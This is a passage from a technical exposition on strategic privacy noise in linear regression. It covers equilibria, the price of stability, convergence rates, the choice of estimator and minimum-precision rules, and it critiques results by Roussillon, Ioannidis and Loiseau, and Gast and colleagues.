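With the cost λ², she supplied about a sixth of the total precision. When p is above 1, a small first disclosure has almost no privacy cost, so every user whose features carry any information contributes something. Strict convexity alone does not guarantee this, because a patient with cost λ + λ² gives up a full unit of privacy per unit of precision from the start and may contribute nothing.

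Even slightly convex privacy costs can move the equilibrium far from the optimal design. Roussillon and colleagues computed the equilibrium for ten users who fit a cubic curve, with feature values drawn uniformly from the integers between −10 and 10 and privacy costs λᵖ. The optimal design puts no weight on x = 0. The users came close to that design at p = 1.01, but at p = 1.2 they supplied more precision at x = 0 than anywhere else. Precision was spread even more evenly across feature values at higher exponents. Varying the degree of the curve changed the optimal design a good deal but hardly affected the equilibrium at p = 1.2 or 1.5. The frequency of each feature value made almost no difference near p = 1, but rare values received less precision when costs were more convex.

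Accuracy is far less sensitive to such small changes in p. For a mean estimated from ten identical users' data, the variance is 0.99 at p = 1.01 and 0.88 at p = 1.2. An analyst who knows only that costs are roughly linear can therefore predict a study's accuracy fairly well, but not which users will supply the precise data.

### From costs to noise and back

To predict the noise, the analyst specifies each user's privacy cost and features, then minimises Φ with every precision between 0 and 1/σ². Standard software can solve this convex optimisation problem for large numbers of users. User i will then add noise with variance 1/λᵢ − σ², and inverting the information matrix gives the accuracy of the estimate.

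The procedure is less reliable when privacy costs are linear in ε, because a solver may stop at one of several local minima. For the plain average, Bassily and colleagues avoid this problem with a formula for each user's choice. If each of n users has privacy cost cε, each chooses ε = (4/(n²c))^(1/3), which is 0.34 for ten users with c = 1. In their full model, users also decide whether to join, and only those who join receive the estimate. Finding the stable groups can require checking all 2ⁿ possible groups.

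The analyst can also use the first-order condition to infer privacy costs from the precisions users choose. If she observes everyone's precision, she can compute the right side, which equals each user's marginal privacy cost at the precision that user chose. When ten users each report at precision 0.171, their marginal privacy cost there must be 1/1.71² = 0.342. One study gives each user's marginal cost at only one precision. Suppose the same people later take part in a study with 100 users, where everyone reports at 0.037 and the marginal cost is 0.074. Precision and marginal cost have both fallen by a factor of about 4.6, so marginal cost is proportional to precision and p is 2.

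This inference assumes that the users are in equilibrium and care equally about both studies. A user who adds a lot of noise may value her privacy highly or may have little interest in the result, and an analyst cannot tell which from her precision alone. The same ambiguity affected the parking-data choices that Xiong and colleagues collected. Users who withhold their data or report it without noise reveal even less. Withholding shows only that, for that user, the privacy loss from the first unit of precision would outweigh the benefit of a more accurate estimate. A report without noise shows only that the privacy loss from the last unit does not outweigh that benefit.

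### What users need to know

The equilibrium assumes that users know one another's features and privacy costs, but a user can make her own choice with much less information. Other people affect her first-order condition only through the information matrix. When the study estimates a mean, the right side of that condition is the square of the estimate's variance. A user with cost λ² who correctly expects a variance of 0.585 sets 2λ = 0.585² and gets λ = 0.171 without knowing anyone else's cost. An analyst could help by publishing a forecast of the study's accuracy, although users would have to believe it.

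Roussillon and colleagues relax the assumption about features. In their model, each user knows only how features are distributed in the population, and she plans a precision for every feature value she might have. The estimation cost depends on the inverse of the expected information matrix. Minimising the expected estimation cost would be more natural, but that expectation is infinite because there is always some chance that everyone is the same age. Averaging the matrix before inverting it avoids this problem but is somewhat optimistic, since an unlucky mix of ages raises the error more than a lucky mix lowers it. It also removes the infinite-error equilibria, because even a single user's plan covers every age.

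Roussillon and colleagues prove that the two versions of the game are nearly the same in large studies when users have a limited number of different cost functions. Their proof bounds the ratio between the minimum values of the two potentials. The bound is loose at realistic sizes. For 10,000 users with the same squared cost and 21 equally common feature values, it guarantees with about 97% probability that the minimum with known features is at most 1.7 times the other. The actual gap should be much smaller, because the number of users with any given feature value typically varies by only about 5%. Privacy costs are still common knowledge in this model. Roussillon and colleagues suggest that users could instead hold beliefs about one another's costs, and they expect the game to keep its structure, but they do not work out that case.

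## How much accuracy free-riding destroys

When ten users with privacy cost λ² estimate a mean, each reports at precision 0.171, and their estimate has variance 0.585. A planner who could set everyone's noise would compare the users' combined privacy and accuracy costs with the lowest achievable total. An analyst who cares only about accuracy would instead compare the estimate with one from data of fixed quality, such as instrument readings. Free-riding explains only part of the loss in the second comparison, because even a planner would add some noise.

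### The users' total cost

The planner minimises the social cost, which is the sum of all users' costs:

C(λ₁, …, λₙ) = Σcᵢ(λᵢ) + n f(λ₁, …, λₙ).

The social cost is the same as the potential Φ, except that it includes the estimation cost n times. For the ten users it is 10λ² + 1/λ, which is lowest at λ = (1/20)^(1/3) ≈ 0.368.

| | Equilibrium | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of each report | 0.171 | 0.368 |
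| Variance of the estimate | 0.585 | 0.271 |
| Privacy cost per user | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Total cost per user | 0.614 | 0.407 |

Free-riding more than doubles the variance, but it raises the users' total cost by only 51%, because they keep more of their privacy.

The users cannot sustain the optimum by informal agreement. If the other nine report at a precision of 0.368, the tenth minimizes her own cost by cutting her precision to 0.044. This lowers her cost by 0.108, but the extra variance raises the other nine users' combined cost by 0.236.

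The price of stability is the social cost at the best equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost, here 1.51. Using the best equilibrium excludes those with infinite error, which would make the ratio infinite. Ioannidis and Loiseau prove that the price of stability never exceeds n. The best equilibrium minimises Φ, so Φ is no higher there than at the social optimum, where it is no higher than the social cost. The social cost at the equilibrium is at most n times Φ, because multiplying Φ by n counts every privacy cost n times instead of once.

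A bound of 10 says little about a game where the true ratio is 1.51. *Linear Regression from Strategic Data Sources* improves it to

price of stability ≤ n^(q/(p+q)),

where p is now the smallest cost exponent among the users. More exactly, dividing a user's precision by any a above 1 must divide her privacy cost by at least aᵖ.

The proof starts from the social optimum, with total privacy cost P and estimation cost f, and divides every precision by a = n^(1/(p+q)). Total privacy cost falls to at most a⁻ᵖP, and the estimation cost rises to aᑫf. Because aᵖ⁺ᑫ = n, a⁻ᵖ equals aᑫ/n, so Φ at the scaled-down point is at most (aᑫ/n)(P + nf), where P + nf is the optimal social cost. Φ at the equilibrium is no higher than at the scaled-down point, and the equilibrium's social cost is at most n times Φ. The equilibrium's social cost is therefore at most aᑫ = n^(q/(p+q)) times the optimum. The argument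 holds for any user features and any number of estimated coefficients.

With q = 1, the bound is √n for linear costs (p = 1), n^(1/3) for p = 2 and n^(1/4) for p = 3. Ioannidis and Loiseau obtained the same bounds for pure power costs, but for other costs that grow roughly as fast as a cubic, they could only show a bound of √n.

### Is the bound tight?

For the ten users the bound is 10^(1/3) ≈ 2.15, well above 1.51. When all privacy costs have the form rᵢλᵖ and nobody is at the maximum precision in either case, the optimal precisions are exactly n^(1/(p+q)) times the equilibrium ones. At equilibrium p times the total privacy cost equals qf, and at the optimum it equals qnf. Substituting these into the social costs gives the exact ratio:

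n^(q/(p+q)) × (1 + q/(pn)) / (1 + q/p).

The product of the last two factors decreases towards p/(p+q) as n grows, so the ratio approaches two thirds of the bound for p = 2 and q = 1, and half of it for linear costs. The example confirms the growth rate up to a constant factor.

Gast and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the same example of identical users, that the ratio gets arbitrarily close to the bound for large enough n. The error is visible in their preprint, where they drop a factor of nᑫ when simplifying the ratio, so the correction appears to tend to 1. The version revised after peer review keeps the conclusion, and *Asymptotic Degradation of Linear Regression Estimates With Strategic Data Sources* relies on the same computation for its lower bound. The error does not affect the upper bound.

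The error matters for the paper's remark that the worst price of stability approaches n as q tends to infinity. That remark describes the exponent in the bound. With ten users and p = 2, the actual price of stability peaks at about 1.86 near q = 4 and falls to 1.70 at q = 10. For very large q, the estimation cost rises steeply once total precision drops below 1, and the planner and the users both end up with a total precision close to 1.

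### Accuracy as the study grows

The accuracy of the estimate follows from the potential too. For n identical users with cost λᵖ who estimate a mean, Φ = nλᵖ + (nλ)⁻ᑫ. Write each user's precision as λ = μ n^(−(1+q)/(p+q)). Both terms then contain the same power of n, and

Φ = n^(−q(p−1)/(p+q)) × (μᵖ + μ⁻ᑫ).

The best μ is the same for every n, so the estimation cost at equilibrium is the single-user cost multiplied by n^(−q(p−1)/(p+q)). Roussillon and colleagues prove this for regressions with any number of coefficients, in their version of the game where users know only the distribution of features. They omit the maximum precision, which has no effect once n is large.

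If data quality is fixed, the variance falls as 1/n, so doubling the number of users halves it. The table gives the corresponding figures for q = 1 when users choose the noise and when a planner does.

| Cost exponent p | Variance under a planner | Variance at equilibrium | Increase in users that halves the equilibrium variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | constant | none is enough |
| 1.5 | n^(−3/5) | n^(−1/5) | 32 times |
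| 2 | n^(−2/3) | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 3 | n^(−3/4) | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |

The planner's column shows that free-riding explains only part of the slow rates that Roussillon and colleagues attribute to it. As a study grows, each report matters less to the estimate, and at some point even a planner would rather protect privacy than gain accuracy. For p = 2, variance rises by a factor of n^(1/3) from fixed quality to the planner, and by another n^(1/3) from the planner to the equilibrium. With a hundred users at equilibrium, the estimate has a variance of 0.271, which a planner would get with ten users.

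This planner counts only the users' own benefit from the estimate. If the study also helps patients who never took part, the best precision is higher and the shortfall is larger.

Roussillon and colleagues report that the estimation cost converges faster when the error exponent q is larger, but this cost is the variance raised to the power q. The variance itself falls as n^(−(p−1)/(p+q)), which is slower for larger q. Raising a small variance to a higher power makes it seem negligible, so users add more noise. When p = 2 and users care about the squared variance (q = 2), the variance falls as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many users.

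### When more data stop helping

An estimator is consistent if its estimate converges to the true value as data accumulate. GLS is consistent for data of fixed quality, and it remains so when all users have the same cost exponent above 1, but not when costs are linear. For example, if users are estimating a mean and each one's privacy cost equals their chosen precision λ, their total precision is 1 however many users there are, so the variance stays at 1. When a new user contributes precision, the others reduce theirs by the same amount. A planner would raise the total precision to √n, where n is the number of users, and the variance would go to zero as n grows.

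For a mean with q = 1, any user who reports data has a marginal privacy cost no higher than the square of the variance. So if every user's marginal cost of precision starts at s or more, the variance cannot fall below √s. For example, users with cost λ + λ² have s = 1. Their estimate has variance 1.09 with ten users and 1.01 with a hundred, even though their costs are strictly convex.

Accuracy is even worse when privacy costs are linear in ε. In the plain-average model of Bassily and colleagues, with values between 0 and 1 and a privacy cost of ε, the privacy noise alone contributes a variance of 1.71 with ten users and 3.68 with a hundred if everyone takes part. Guessing one half would give a squared error of at most 0.25. This growth in variance matches the rate formula, which gives n^(1/3) instead of n^(−1/3) when p = 1/2. Under GLS, there is an equilibrium in which one user supplies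 all the precision and the rest withhold their data, so accuracy does not depend on the number of users.

The failure under linear costs also depends on nobody being nearly indifferent to privacy. Suppose users have costs rλ, with r spread evenly between 0 and 1, and inherent noise has variance 1. In a study of 1,000 people, the ten or so with r below 0.01 report their true values and everyone else withholds. The estimate's variance is about 0.1, and it falls as n^(−1/3) because a larger study contains more people with very low costs. Roussillon and colleagues exclude such people by assuming that all privacy costs stay above some fixed positive function. Surveys and experiments find that people differ so much in how they value privacy that this assumption looks doubtful for a broad population.

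### Users with different cost exponents

For costs of different shapes, Roussillon and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds. Suppose that multiplying a precision by a > 1 multiplies every user's privacy cost by at least a to the power p_min and at most a to the power p_max. Then there are constants d and D, independent of n, such that

d n^(−A−α) ≤ f ≤ D n^(−A),

with A = q(p_min − 1)/(p_min + q) and α = q(q + 1)(p_max − p_min)/(p_max(p_min + q)).

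When the exponents are equal, α is zero and the bounds give the rate for identical users. When they differ, the bounds are far apart. For exponents between 2 and 3 and q = 1, the variance falls between n^(−1/3) and n^(−5/9). The n^(−5/9) rate is faster even than n^(−1/2), the rate if everyone had p = 3. Roussillon and colleagues do not know whether any game converges that fast or whether the bound is loose.

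Much of the gap arises because users with different costs can satisfy the theorem with the same p_min and p_max. The two examples below both have p_min = 1 and p_max = 2, for which the theorem allows anything from no improvement to n^(−1/2). If everyone has cost λ + λ², the variance never falls below 1. If half the users have cost λ and half have cost λ², the users with linear costs withhold their data once the variance is below 1, and the others reduce the variance as n^(−1/3), to 0.16 with 1,000 users.

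In such a mixed population, the users with the highest exponent eventually determine the rate, because their privacy cost is almost zero when their reports are very noisy. When half of 1,000 users have cost λ² and half have λ³, the λ³ users supply about 95% of the precision. The variance is 0.057, compared with 0.042 if all users had cost λ³ and 0.126 if all had λ². So for an analyst using GLS to estimate a mean, the upper bound is probably too pessimistic whenever a fixed share of users has strongly convex costs.

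### Choosing a sample size

Roussillon and colleagues note that a study aiming for a given precision needs more participants when users choose their own noise. The number can be far larger than a pilot suggests. Suppose an analyst runs a pilot with ten users whose privacy cost is λ², and wants a final variance of 0.1. The pilot reports each have variance 5.85, so the usual calculation gives 59 users. But in a study of 59, users add more noise than they did in the pilot, so the final variance is 0.32, and the analyst would need 2,000 users to reach 0.1.

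For q = 1 and p above 1, the corrected rule is

n = n_pilot × (pilot variance / target variance)^((p+1)/(p−1)).

The exponent is 3 for p = 2. For p = 3 it is 2, and the same pilot result would require only about 340 users. At p = 1.2 it is 11, and recruiting more people is not a realistic way to improve the estimate. The analyst therefore needs a good estimate of p before fixing the sample size, which requires pilots of at least two different sizes.

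The rule applies only where users are already adding noise. If inherent noise has variance 100 and the privacy cost is λ², users report their true values in any study of up to about 700 people, and the estimate's variance falls as 1/n to about 0.14. Beyond that size, it falls more slowly, as n^(−1/3). If the privacy cost is λ instead, the variance stops falling at 100 users, when it reaches 1. Free-riding may therefore not affect a small study of a very noisy quantity.

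A few participants who are unconcerned about privacy also greatly reduce the number of users needed. If 5% of users report their true values whatever the others do, and inherent noise has variance 1, their data alone give an estimate with variance 20/n. Under GLS, the remaining users' data can only lower this variance. The ordinary 1/n rate therefore returns, and reaching a variance of 0.1 takes at most 200 users instead of 2,000.

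The slow rates depend on people adding more noise in larger studies because their own data is needed less. This is a behavioural assumption, which the proofs do not test. A patient who takes part partly out of duty, or because she likes to help, has a reason to be precise that does not weaken as the study grows. Her precision would level off at some positive value, and the variance would eventually fall as 1/n again. An analyst could check the assumption before a large study by telling pilot groups different planned sample sizes and comparing how much noise they choose.

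## Choosing the estimator when users respond to it

When users add more noise as a study grows, recruiting more of them is an inefficient way to gain accuracy. The analyst can also choose an estimator that leads users to add less noise. The design problem is to announce the estimator whose equilibrium has the lowest estimation cost.

### GLS plus a perturbation

The proof of Aitken's theorem splits any linear unbiased estimator into GLS and an adjustment. In matrix form,

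β̂ = [(XᵀΛX)⁻¹XᵀΛ + Dᵀ]ỹ, with DᵀX = 0.

The matrix D, the perturbation, has one row per user and one column per coefficient, and the condition DᵀX = 0 keeps the estimate unbiased. The covariance matrix is

(XᵀΛX)⁻¹ + DᵀΛ⁻¹D.

For a mean, D is a list of adjustments dᵢ, one per user, and the variance is 1/Σλ + Σdᵢ²/λᵢ.

Ioannidis and Loiseau consider an analyst who fixes D in advance. D may depend on the users' features but not on their precisions. The GLS part of each weight still shrinks when a user adds noise, but the adjustment stays the same. The game keeps its potential function, with the new variance in place of the old one, and a user's first-order condition for a mean becomes

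cᵢ′(λᵢ) = 1/(Σλ)² + dᵢ²/λᵢ².

The last term gives users an extra reason to be precise, and it is largest for those with the noisiest reports. Creating this incentive increases the variance of the analyst's estimate by Σdᵢ²/λᵢ.

### The 2013 theorem and its counterexample

This trade can be worth making. *Linear Regression from Strategic Data Sources* shows with a two-user example that a theorem Ioannidis and Loiseau stated in 2013 is false in general. According to the theorem, when the estimation cost is the trace of the covariance matrix, no fixed D gives a lower estimation cost at equilibrium than GLS does.

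The two users estimate a mean. At precision λ, one has privacy cost λ^1.01 and the other λ^20. The first cost is much larger at precisions below 1, so the first user is the reluctant user and the second is the willing user. Under GLS, the reluctant user reports at precision 0.15 and the willing user at 0.85, and the estimate has variance 0.996.

If the analyst shifts a fixed weight of √δ from one report to the other, this adds δ(1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂) to the variance, whichever way the weight moves. With δ = 0.012, the shift is 0.11. The reluctant user raises her precision to 0.26, and the willing user lowers hers very slightly. The GLS part of the variance drops from 0.996 to 0.905 and the perturbation adds 0.060, for a total of 0.965 (the paper gives 0.964). At larger values of δ, the added variance outweighs the gain in precision.

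The example works because the two users respond very differently to incentives. The reluctant user's marginal privacy cost is almost flat, rising only from 0.991 to 0.996 as her precision goes from 0.15 to 0.26, so a small extra incentive raises her precision substantially. The willing user's marginal cost is proportional to λ^19, so incentives barely change her choice.

It also shows where the 2013 proof goes wrong. That proof multiplies D by a factor a, raises a from 0 to 1, and follows the equilibrium as it moves. For a mean, as long as no user is at a limit, the variance changes at the rate

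½ Σ λᵢcᵢ″(λᵢ)(dλᵢ/da) + a Σ dᵢ²/λᵢ.

The second sum is never negative. The first is also never negative if no user's precision falls along the way, and the proof relies on a lemma stating that no user's precision does fall. But the willing user's precision falls from 0.854 to 0.846 because she free-rides on the reluctant user's better data. This small drop has a large effect because λc″ is about 19 for her and 0.01 for the reluctant user.

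### How different the users have to be

The same calculation tells us when a small perturbation of GLS helps. Suppose the users estimating a mean have power costs with one of two exponents, p_low or p_high, nobody is at the maximum precision, and the analyst perturbs only the weights of users with the lower exponent. If those users supply a small share of the total precision, a small perturbation reduces the variance when

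p_low < 2p_high/(p_high + 1).

The threshold is 1.33 for p_high = 2 and 1.5 for p_high = 3. It never reaches 2, so a small perturbation can't help when every exponent is 2 or more. The condition gets stricter as the share of the total precision grows, and when that share is half, no lower exponent satisfies it.

Gast and colleagues use the same idea in a second example, with four users. They perturb only the weights of the two less generous users, and this beats GLS even when the privacy costs are much closer together than λ^1.01 and λ^20. The gains are small. For instance, with two users at exponent 1.2 and two at exponent 3, the best such perturbation lowers the variance from 0.858 to 0.855.

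Gast and colleagues' third set of examples concerns regressions with d coefficients and d + 1 users. Each of the first d users has a different single nonzero feature, and the last user has every feature equal to 1. The perturbation again makes one user, the last, more precise, while the others hardly react. The largest gain they find seems to shrink as d grows. With only d users, GLS is the only linear unbiased estimator. They conjecture that for any features with at least d + 1 users, some set of privacy costs makes GLS suboptimal.

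### Users with the same cost exponent

GLS does remain the best choice of this kind when every user's privacy cost has the form rᵢλᵖ with a common p, provided that nobody reaches the maximum precision. The proof is short. For any given precisions, Aitken's theorem says that another estimator L has at least as high an estimation cost as GLS. The privacy costs are the same under both, so the potential under L is at least as high everywhere, and so is its minimum:

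Φ_L(λ_L*) ≥ Φ_GLS(λ_GLS*).

Doubling every precision halves both parts of the covariance matrix, so the scaling identity pΣcᵢ = qf holds at both equilibria. The potential at each equilibrium is therefore (1 + q/p) times the estimation cost there. Dividing the inequality between the two potentials by this factor gives f_L ≥ f_GLS.

The conclusion is weaker than Aitken's because it covers only the single number f that users care about. Another estimator could still do better on one coefficient.

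The result also depends on the proviso about maximum precision, which Gast and colleagues omit. Suppose σ² is 1 and two users have privacy costs λ and 0.1λ. Under GLS, the second user reports her true value, the first withholds her data, and the variance is 1. A perturbation with δ = 0.02 lowers the variance to 0.91, and the plain average lowers it to 0.75. The second user cannot go above precision 1 and does not want to go below it, so she behaves like a user with a very steep privacy cost. The two users' responses are therefore as unequal as in the first counterexample, even though their exponents are equal.

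When exponents differ, the potential is at least 1 + q/p_max times the estimation cost under GLS, and at most 1 + q/p_min times the estimation cost under the other estimator. The same comparison then gives

f_GLS ≤ [p_max(q + p_min)] / [p_min(q + p_max)] × f_L.

The factor is 1.9 for the two-user example, where the perturbation improves on GLS by only 3%. Gast and colleagues believe the bound is loose. For q = 1 the factor is never above 2, and with exponents between 2 and 3 it is 1.125, so in that case an analyst could gain at most 11% by using an estimator other than GLS.

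The bound does not depend on the number of users, so *Asymptotic Degradation of Linear Regression Estimates With Strategic Data Sources* treats the choice of estimator as secondary to the rate of convergence, which that choice cannot change. But a constant-factor improvement matters more than usual when convergence is slow. If the variance falls as n^(−1/3), reducing it by 10% has the same effect as recruiting 37% more users.

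### Fixed weights

An analyst can depart further from GLS by fixing the weights themselves. For a mean, fixed weights wᵢ give a variance of Σwᵢ²/λᵢ, and each user sets

cᵢ′(λᵢ) = wᵢ²/λᵢ².

As with the plain average, a user's best choice does not depend on the other users' precisions, so she doesn't need to know their privacy costs or guess how they will behave. She also can't reduce the harm from her noise by adding so much that the analyst ignores her.

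In the two-user example, equal weights raise the reluctant user's precision from 0.15 to 0.50 and lower the willing user's from 0.85 to 0.81. The variance falls from 0.996 to 0.809, a far larger improvement than any perturbation of GLS achieves in the example. The bound of 1.9 still applies, because doubling every precision still halves the variance.

The analyst can also reproduce GLS exactly with fixed weights, by calculating the weights GLS would give at its equilibrium, here 0.15 and 0.85, and announcing them as fixed. Users then face the same marginal incentives and choose the same precisions. This works for regressions as well as means, because GLS minimises the variance over all weights, so a slight change in the weights has no direct effect on the variance at that point. The best fixed weights are therefore never worse than GLS.

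They are strictly better whenever users who contribute to the estimate have different cost exponents and are below the maximum precision. Starting from the GLS weights, an extra unit of weight on user i raises the variance by 2pᵢ/(pᵢ + 1) times its current value, once we allow for her response. That is less for a user with a lower exponent, because she responds more strongly. So the analyst should move weight towards the low exponents until

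wᵢ is proportional to (1 + 1/pᵢ)λᵢ.

GLS weights are proportional to λᵢ alone. For convex power costs, 1 + 1/p lies between 1 and 2, so the ratio of any two users' best fixed weights differs from their GLS ratio by at most a factor of 2. In the two-user example, the best fixed weights are 0.58 for the reluctant user, whose report is noisier, and 0.42 for the willing one. These weights give a variance of 0.802.

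To apply the rule, the analyst has to know each user's exponent and the size of her privacy cost, and mistakes can greatly increase the variance. Suppose two users have equal exponents but costs of λ and 10,000λ. If the analyst takes the plain average, the users report at precisions 0.5 and 0.005, and the variance is 50.5. GLS would have given a variance of 1, with all the precision coming from the first user. Because the exponents are equal, the analyst had nothing to gain by leaving GLS.

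### Ordinary least squares in large studies

OLS is the most familiar estimator with fixed weights, and the analyst can use it without knowing the precisions. Roussillon and colleagues suggest it for cases where users might exaggerate their precision or cannot measure it. They prove that when all users' costs meet the conditions of their main theorem, the estimation cost has the same upper and lower bounds under OLS as under GLS. The upper bound carries over because OLS and GLS give the same estimate when everyone reports at the same precision, and the lower bound carries over because OLS is never more accurate than GLS for any given precisions.

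The two estimators behave differently when a few users fall outside those conditions. Roussillon and colleagues show that under GLS the estimation cost at equilibrium falls at least as fast as the rate guaranteed for any subset of the users on their own. OLS lacks this guarantee, as their example with n users who have privacy cost λᵖ and one who has cost (n + 1)²λ shows. That user chooses precision 1/(n + 1)², which adds exactly 1 to the variance of the plain average for any n. With p = 2 and n = 100, the variance is 1.27 under OLS and 0.27 under GLS. Excluding that user would lower the OLS variance to 0.27 as well.

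This example is somewhat contrived, because the difficult user's privacy cost has to grow with the square of the study's size. A user with a fixed cost of 10,000λ adds 0.99 to the variance among 101 users but only 0.01 among 10,000. A more realistic danger is a fixed share of users with linear costs. If half of the users have cost λ and half have λ², those with linear costs add 0.5 to the variance of the plain average in a study of any size. With 1,000 users, the total variance is 0.56, compared with 0.16 under GLS.

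Whether equal weights beat GLS can depend on the number of users. With exponents 1.2 and 3 in equal numbers, equal weights give a variance of 0.808 for four users, compared with 0.858 under GLS. For a hundred users, equal weights give 0.423 and GLS gives 0.186. In a small group, the benefit of getting better data from reluctant users outweighs the harm from their noise, but a large group has enough willing users to do without them.

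### Keeping the promise

All of these gains depend on the analyst not switching to GLS once the reports arrive. In the two-user example with δ = 0.012, switching would lower the variance from 0.965 to 0.905. If she had announced the plain average, switching would lower it from 0.809 to 0.763. But if the users expect her to switch, the variance is 0.996.

This promise is unusually hard to keep because, once the reports are in, nobody wants her to keep it. The users have already given up their privacy by then, and they too prefer the more accurate estimate. A contract that either side could waive would not bind her. Publishing the reports and their precisions would not help either, since anyone could then compute the GLS estimate.

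The analyst can commit to the plain average by arranging never to learn the precisions, for example by having the database withhold them, so that she cannot compute the GLS weights. This works less well for unequal fixed weights, because users who know why she chose them also know roughly what precisions she expects. The only fixed weights she would not be tempted to replace are those that GLS would produce at equilibrium.

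### Users who can leave

The perturbed estimators also assume that nobody can leave. If user i has a fixed weight or a nonzero adjustment dᵢ, infinite noise in her report makes the estimator's variance infinite, and this possibility keeps her report precise. In a real study, a patient can withdraw, and the analyst would then presumably estimate from the remaining patients.

Allowing the reluctant user to leave makes no difference under GLS, because she could already report at precision 0. Under the other estimators, leaving is a new option, and she may take it. The table shows her total cost if she stays and if she leaves, with the willing user's precision held fixed.

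| Estimator | Reluctant user's precision | Variance | Her cost if she stays | Her cost if she leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLS | 0.15 | 0.996 | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| Perturbation, δ = 0.002 | 0.18 | 0.980 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| Perturbation, δ = 0.012 | 0.26 | 0.965 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| Fixed weights 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.884 | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| Plain average | 0.50 | 0.809 | 1.30 | 1.23 |

She leaves under both the perturbation with δ = 0.012 and the plain average. She stays under the smaller perturbation, but it achieves only about half of the improvement. Fixed weights do better here too. With a weight of 0.3 on her report, she stays and the variance is 11% below that of GLS.

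These comparisons favour the analyst, because the willing user would probably notice the reluctant user's departure and add less noise. Alone, the willing user would choose a precision of 0.87, and the reluctant user's cost after leaving would be 1.153. Neither δ = 0.002 nor weights of 0.3 and 0.7 would then keep the reluctant user in the study. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would just keep her in, with a cost to her of 1.151 and a variance of 0.953.

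The table also shows how the better estimate affects each user's cost. Under the plain average, the reluctant user's cost is 0.16 higher than under GLS and the willing user's is 0.21 lower, so their combined cost is slightly lower. With δ = 0.012, their combined cost rises from 2.18 to 2.22, even though the estimate is more accurate.

In a large study there is less room to press anyone, because a single user's departure hardly affects the estimate. Suppose the analyst uses fixed weights for a mean and rescales them when someone leaves. A user with a power cost then stays only if

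wᵢ ≤ [2pᵢ/(pᵢ + 1)] × λᵢf,

where f is the variance of the estimate. GLS would give her a weight of λᵢf. At p = 2 the analyst can exceed that by a third, but at p = 1.01 by only half a percent. Users with nearly linear costs respond most strongly to a higher weight, and they are also the first to leave. If withdrawal is free, the case for departing from GLS is therefore mostly a case about small groups, such as a few hospitals pooling their records.

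Free withdrawal does remove the worst failures of the plain average. The user with cost 10,000λ would have a total cost of 100.5 if she stayed and 2 if she left. The difficult user in the OLS example would also leave, as would the 500 users with linear costs in the study of 1,000. The plain average of the remaining 500 reports would then have a variance of 0.16, the same as under GLS.

### Perturbations that depend on reported precision

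Gast and colleagues prove their results for a D that does not change with the precisions. They warn that if D can depend on precision arbitrarily, the game may have several equilibria with finite error, or none. Fixed weights avoid this problem even though their D, the difference from the GLS weights, changes with every report. The variance they produce is convex, and the equilibrium is unique.

An analyst can sometimes get a lower variance than GLS gives by threatening to ruin the estimate if users add too much noise. For example, the ten users with privacy cost λ² each report at precision 0.171 under GLS. Suppose the analyst announces that she will use GLS if every report has a precision of at least 0.368, and otherwise will use large positive and negative weights that make the estimate worthless. Each user then complies if the other nine do, and when all ten comply, the variance is 0.271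 instead of 0.585. Because these users are identical, the example shows that the optimality of GLS for equal exponents does not extend to estimators that use such threats.

The same announcement has a second equilibrium in which everyone withholds, since no single user can then improve the estimate enough to matter. If the analyst instead demands a precision strictly above 0.368, the good equilibrium disappears, because each user wants to be as close to 0.368 as possible without reaching it and so has no best choice. This happens because the variance jumps at the threshold. The game still has a potential function, since all users share one estimation cost. If the variance changed continuously with the precisions, that function would have a minimum and the game would have an equilibrium.

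The threat is also hard to believe. An analyst with ten usable reports, one of them slightly too noisy, has no reason to ruin her own estimate. And if she drops users who leave and keeps her promise to the rest, a user's loss is 0.407 from complying and only 0.302 from leaving.

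## Minimum precision and centrally set noise

The threat to ruin the estimate failed because users could leave and still benefit from the data of those who stayed. The analyst can make a milder demand by announcing a minimum precision η. Each user then either reports with precision of at least η or withholds her data. A hospital database could enforce the minimum by not offering noisier settings. Otherwise, the analyst would be tempted to accept reports below it, since under GLS even a very noisy report improves the estimate.

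In *A Short Paper on the Incentives to Share Private Information*, Chessa, Grossklags and Loiseau proved that when all users have the same power-function cost, some minimum precision always improves the estimate, unless users already report their true values. In a longer follow-up study, Chessa and colleagues found the best minimum and extended the result to other convex costs.

### Why users accept a minimum

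When the ten users with privacy cost λ² estimate a mean and choose their precision freely, each reports at precision 0.171 and has a privacy cost of 0.029. If one of them withheld her data, the variance would rise from 0.585 to 0.650, a loss of 0.065 to her. She therefore prefers reporting at her chosen precision to withholding by a margin of 0.036. Because of this margin, the analyst can get more precise data by setting a minimum precision somewhat above 0.171 and letting users choose only between withholding and meeting the minimum.

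Suppose all n users report at η. A user who withholds saves c(η) and raises the variance from 1/(nη) to 1/((n − 1)η). She stays if

c(η) ≤ 1/(n(n − 1)η).

With cost rλᵖ, the highest minimum that everyone accepts is

η* = (1/(r n(n − 1)))^(1/(p+1)),

or 1/σ² if that is smaller. For the ten users η* is (1/90)^(1/3) ≈ 0.223, and the variance falls from 0.585 to 0.448.

The rule also benefits the users, lowering each one's total cost from 0.614 to 0.498, more than halfway to the planner's 0.407. No user would raise her precision to 0.223 on her own, but under the rule the other nine raise theirs too, and she benefits from that.

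A minimum that is too high drives users away. The table shows how many of the ten report at equilibrium.

| Minimum precision | Users who report | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 0.585 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 0.500 |
| 0.223 | 10 | 0.448 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 0.500 |
| 0.30 | 6 | 0.556 |
| 0.40 | 4 | 0.625 |

At 0.25, the two users who withhold are better off than the eight who report, and the model does not determine which two users withhold. At exactly η*, each user is indifferent between reporting and withholding, so a careful analyst would set the minimum slightly below η*.

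### The gain in large studies

When nobody is at the maximum precision, the variance under free choice divided by the variance under the best minimum is

(pn/(n − 1))^(1/(p+1)).

The ratio does not depend on r, the size of the privacy cost. As n grows, it approaches p^(1/(p+1)), which is 1.26 for p = 2, so the variance is 21% lower than under free choice. The reduction peaks at about 24% near p = 3.6 and disappears for linear costs. Chessa and colleagues report improvements of 20–40% in their simulations, but these figures are based on variance ratios of 1.2 to 1.4, which correspond to reductions in variance of 17–29%.

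The gain is a constant factor, so at p = 2 the variance still falls only as n^(−1/3). At that rate, the rule has the same effect in a large study as doubling the number of users. With the rule, for example, reaching a variance of 0.1 takes about 1,000 users instead of 2,000.

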